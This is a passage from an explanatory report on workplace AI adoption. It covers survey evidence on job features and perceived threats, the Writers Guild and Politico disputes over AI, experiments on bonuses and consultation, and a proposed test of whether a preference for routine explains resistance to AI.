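Employees could also keep their jobs but earn less. Lichtenberg describes an analysis of 321 American occupations by economists at the investment firm Apollo. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations with the most AI use slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to other occupations, while employment did not change significantly. Other researchers have found little evidence of lower wages in most datasets, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if Apollo's economists are right, employees could reasonably object to AI even with a guarantee against redundancy.

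Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, compared several explanations at once. They surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation about their jobs and about four ways in which AI might threaten them. The table shows how each was associated with the odds of using AI, with the others held constant. The odds are the number of users for each non-user, and a figure above 1 means that people with a higher score were more likely to use it:

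| Feature of the job or perceived threat | Change in the odds | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | × 1.37 | No |
| Autonomy over methods and schedule | × 1.22 | No |
| Loss of control over one's work | × 1.12 | Barely not |
| Loss of skills and expertise | × 1.04 | Yes |
| More tasks and responsibilities | × 0.98 | Yes |
| Effect of the work on other people | × 0.97 | Yes |
| Feedback | × 0.97 | Yes |
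| Loss of status or position | × 0.90 | Yes |

If 60 per cent of employees used AI, for example, multiplying the odds by 1.22 would bring the share to about 65 per cent. So employees with more autonomy were somewhat more likely to use AI, while fears about skills and status made little difference. People who felt that AI was reducing their control were, if anything, slightly more likely to use it. Some may have felt this way because their employer expected them to use it.

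The questionnaire measured how much autonomy employees had, not how much they wanted, so these results don't show that people who want autonomy accept AI more readily. Employees with more autonomy may do varied desk work in which AI is useful, or be free to try it. All eight factors together accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the variation in how often users turned to AI.

Reich and colleagues also found that people who said AI had brought them more tasks and responsibilities had used it for longer. This fits poorly with the theory that people avoid AI because they don't want a more demanding job, but long use could itself have created the extra work. People whose work had a larger effect on others had used AI for a shorter time, perhaps because they were cautious about relying on it when mistakes matter.

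### What workers have bargained for

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Pay and the number of writers on each show were central to the dispute, but the guild also wanted limits on AI. It asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not to use AI output as source material, and not to train AI on its members' work. The studios at first offered only a yearly meeting to discuss new technology.

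Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material. This protected writers' pay and credit, because a studio could otherwise have generated a rough script and hired a writer at the lower rate for rewriting it. Studios also have to tell a writer if any material they give her is AI-generated. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to. The guild did not win a ban on training AI with scripts, though it kept the right to argue that the practice is illegal.

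The AI terms therefore dealt mainly with pay, credit and control over how to work. The writers didn't ask for a general ban on using AI. They won roughly what the German employees preferred in Lünich and colleagues' experiment, the freedom not to use the tool.

A dispute between Politico, an American political news organisation, and its journalists was more about accountability. The journalists' union contract required 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially affect their work, and human oversight of any AI used in gathering news. Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and later offered subscribers a tool that produced policy reports. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The journalists were already answerable for following rules on accuracy, and they objected to AI publishing under Politico's name without meeting those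 rules.

Both disputes reveal little about employees who prefer routine, because they involved people whose work depends on their own judgement. Polls show that the wish for rules extends well beyond such groups. St. Paul Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten respondents backed most of the protections proposed by the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, including training and transparency. *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that 77 per cent of the 26,000 people in a European Commission survey thought it important to have rules that involve workers in the design and adoption of new technology. However, respondents could support these measures without giving anything up, and did not have to choose between a say and higher pay.

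### Do consultation, training and bonuses help?

In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared giving workers a say in how a new technology is used with giving them a share of the gains from it. In January 2024, they surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, who all read about an imaginary new technology called Alpha. One group was told only that their employer would give it to them. A second group was told they could also give input on how best to use it, and a third that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. Workers then predicted how Alpha would affect their productivity, pay, control over their work, career and job security.

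The bonus made their predictions slightly more positive, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It improved their expectations about job security as well as pay. The offer of a say had no clear effect and may even have made their predictions slightly more negative (−0.03). Amazon, which uses many warehouse robots, sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it independently.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that reading one sentence about giving input is a weak substitute for being heard. Employees who have filled in suggestion forms before may assume that nobody will read the next one. The researchers' other explanation is that only some workers care about having input, since more workers rated pay and safety as important than rated control over their work as important. The experiment also measured what people expected from Alpha, and someone may expect little from a technology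 but use it willingly because her employer asked for her opinion.

This result is compatible with the German experiment, because someone who dislikes responsibility could want permission to ignore AI without wanting a say in how the company uses it. Having a say means going to meetings and perhaps arguing with the boss, while permission to ignore AI requires nothing of the employee.

Germany is a good place to study real consultation, because elected works councils there have legal rights over new technology. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers and council members in 2024 and 2025. Both groups reported that acceptance of AI had grown, possibly because employees had more experience of using it. Because consultation was regular and substantial in some companies and full of conflict in others, the overall rise is poor evidence that consultation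 caused acceptance. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which describes a project on these councils, reports that there is little research on how workers' say influences the way firms use AI.

*Making Artificial Intelligence Work at Work* gives more encouraging evidence from employees whose tasks had changed because of AI. Those whose employers had informed, guided and involved them were more satisfied and reported better performance. But employers who do this are probably better to work for in other ways too, which may also explain these results.

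Clear guidance may matter more than a vote in whether workers accept AI. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup's surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after he adjusted for their backgrounds and for other management practices.

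In his model, each worker chooses what share of her tasks to do with AI. She weighs the benefit, which rises with training and clear guidance, against the cost of experimenting, which falls when she feels safe to make mistakes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the cost equals share² / (2 × safety). The best share for her is then:

Share of tasks done with AI = benefit × safety

If the benefit is 0.4 and safety is 0.5, she uses AI for 20 per cent of her tasks. Training that raises the benefit to 0.6 would increase the share to 30 per cent, and so would a promise of fair treatment that raises safety to 0.75. Both together would increase it to 45 per cent, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains. Training adjusters would therefore increase their use of AI less at an insurer that still punishes every error.

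Makridis also followed people who changed employers. Among them, frequent AI use was associated with burnout that was 0.27 standard deviations higher where there was no clear strategy, but only about 0.04 where there was one. The difference is large, but a new employer brings many other changes, and frequent users may be more likely to notice that a strategy exists. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells advice to managers, and he used its data.

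A clear strategy may appeal especially to employees who like rules, because it tells them when they may use AI and what they must check. Makridis's results fit that idea but don't test it, since he did not measure how much structure each person wanted.

### What would a preference for routine predict?

Suppose an insurer tells a claims clerk that AI will process her claims, while she supervises it and decides what to do with those it can't handle. The insurer guarantees her job, pay and workload in writing. If she had resisted AI because she feared for her job or income, and she believes the guarantee, she will probably accept the change. If she likes routine because it spares her decisions, she will probably still object, because her new role requires her to make them.

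Her objection would not be enough to prove a preference for routine, because she might distrust the software or dislike any change. So imagine a second offer with the same guarantee, in which AI makes the difficult decisions and she continues to process ordinary claims from a checklist. The two offers should separate the explanations:

| Main reason for resisting AI | Offer 1: she supervises AI | Offer 2: AI decides, she follows the checklist |
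|---|---|---|
| Fear for her job or pay | Accepts | Accepts |
| Distrust of AI | Resists | Resists |
| Dislike of any change | Resists | Resists |
| Fear of losing status or skill | Probably accepts | Probably resists |
| Preference for routine | Resists | Accepts |

Only someone who prefers routine should reject the first offer and accept the second. Someone in the fourth row might do the reverse, because supervising sounds like a promotion. These predictions assume that the worker won't have to answer for the AI's decisions under the second offer. If she did, she might sensibly refuse it, no matter how much she liked her checklist.

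Nobody seems to have run this test. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) comes fairly close. Its participants decided whether to give each task to a person or to an AI system, and had to consider the person's enjoyment as well as accuracy, but they were dividing up somebody else's work. In *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms*, Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) registered a choice experiment modelled on the one by Maestas and colleagues, but it concerns the adoption of particular AI applications rather than the exchange of one's tasks for supervision.

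Psychologists measure routine seeking, which is how comfortable people are with routines and a stable environment. *Resistance to Change as a Mediator Between Conscientiousness and Teachers’ Job Satisfaction* lists it as one of four parts of a general resistance to change, along with rigid thinking, anxiety about change and a focus on its short-term costs. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees*, resistance to change was one of the strongest predictors of anxiety about AI. That result can't show whether routine seeking explains the link. Also, a person who is anxious about change may be happy to make decisions once she is used to a job.

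Armstrong and colleagues' survey allows an indirect check, because they also asked people what their jobs were like. The table covers office workers, and gives the percentage who expected new technology to improve each aspect of their work minus the percentage who expected it to make that aspect worse:

| What they often do | Pay | Control over their work | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither routine tasks nor complex problems | 5 | 21 | 5 |
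| Routine tasks only | −6 | 11 | −5 |
| Complex problems only | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Both | 25 | 33 | 25 |

People who did only routine tasks were the most pessimistic, but those who combined routine with complex problems were the most optimistic, so routine itself doesn't seem to put people off new technology. Routine tasks had no clear link with attitudes to automation once the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers in all nine countries.

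What people wanted from work mattered slightly more. Those who said that learning and moving up were important to enjoying their work were more positive about automation, but only by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This result is the closest to a test of growth need strength. Those who valued control over their work were no more positive or negative than others. If wanting discretion strongly affected views of automation, the two groups should have differed, though the question was about new technology in general and did not mention supervising AI.

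A proper trial would first measure whether employees would pay to avoid making choices, using a method like that of Freundt and colleagues, and then randomly assign each person one of the two offers. Suppose that among those who dislike choosing, 70 per cent accept the checklist and 40 per cent accept supervision, while among everyone else the figures are 70 and 65 per cent. The gap is 30 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so a dislike of choosing would account for 25 points. With 1,000 employees, a quarter of whom dislike choosing, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the trial could detect a 25-point difference but could easily miss one of 10 points.
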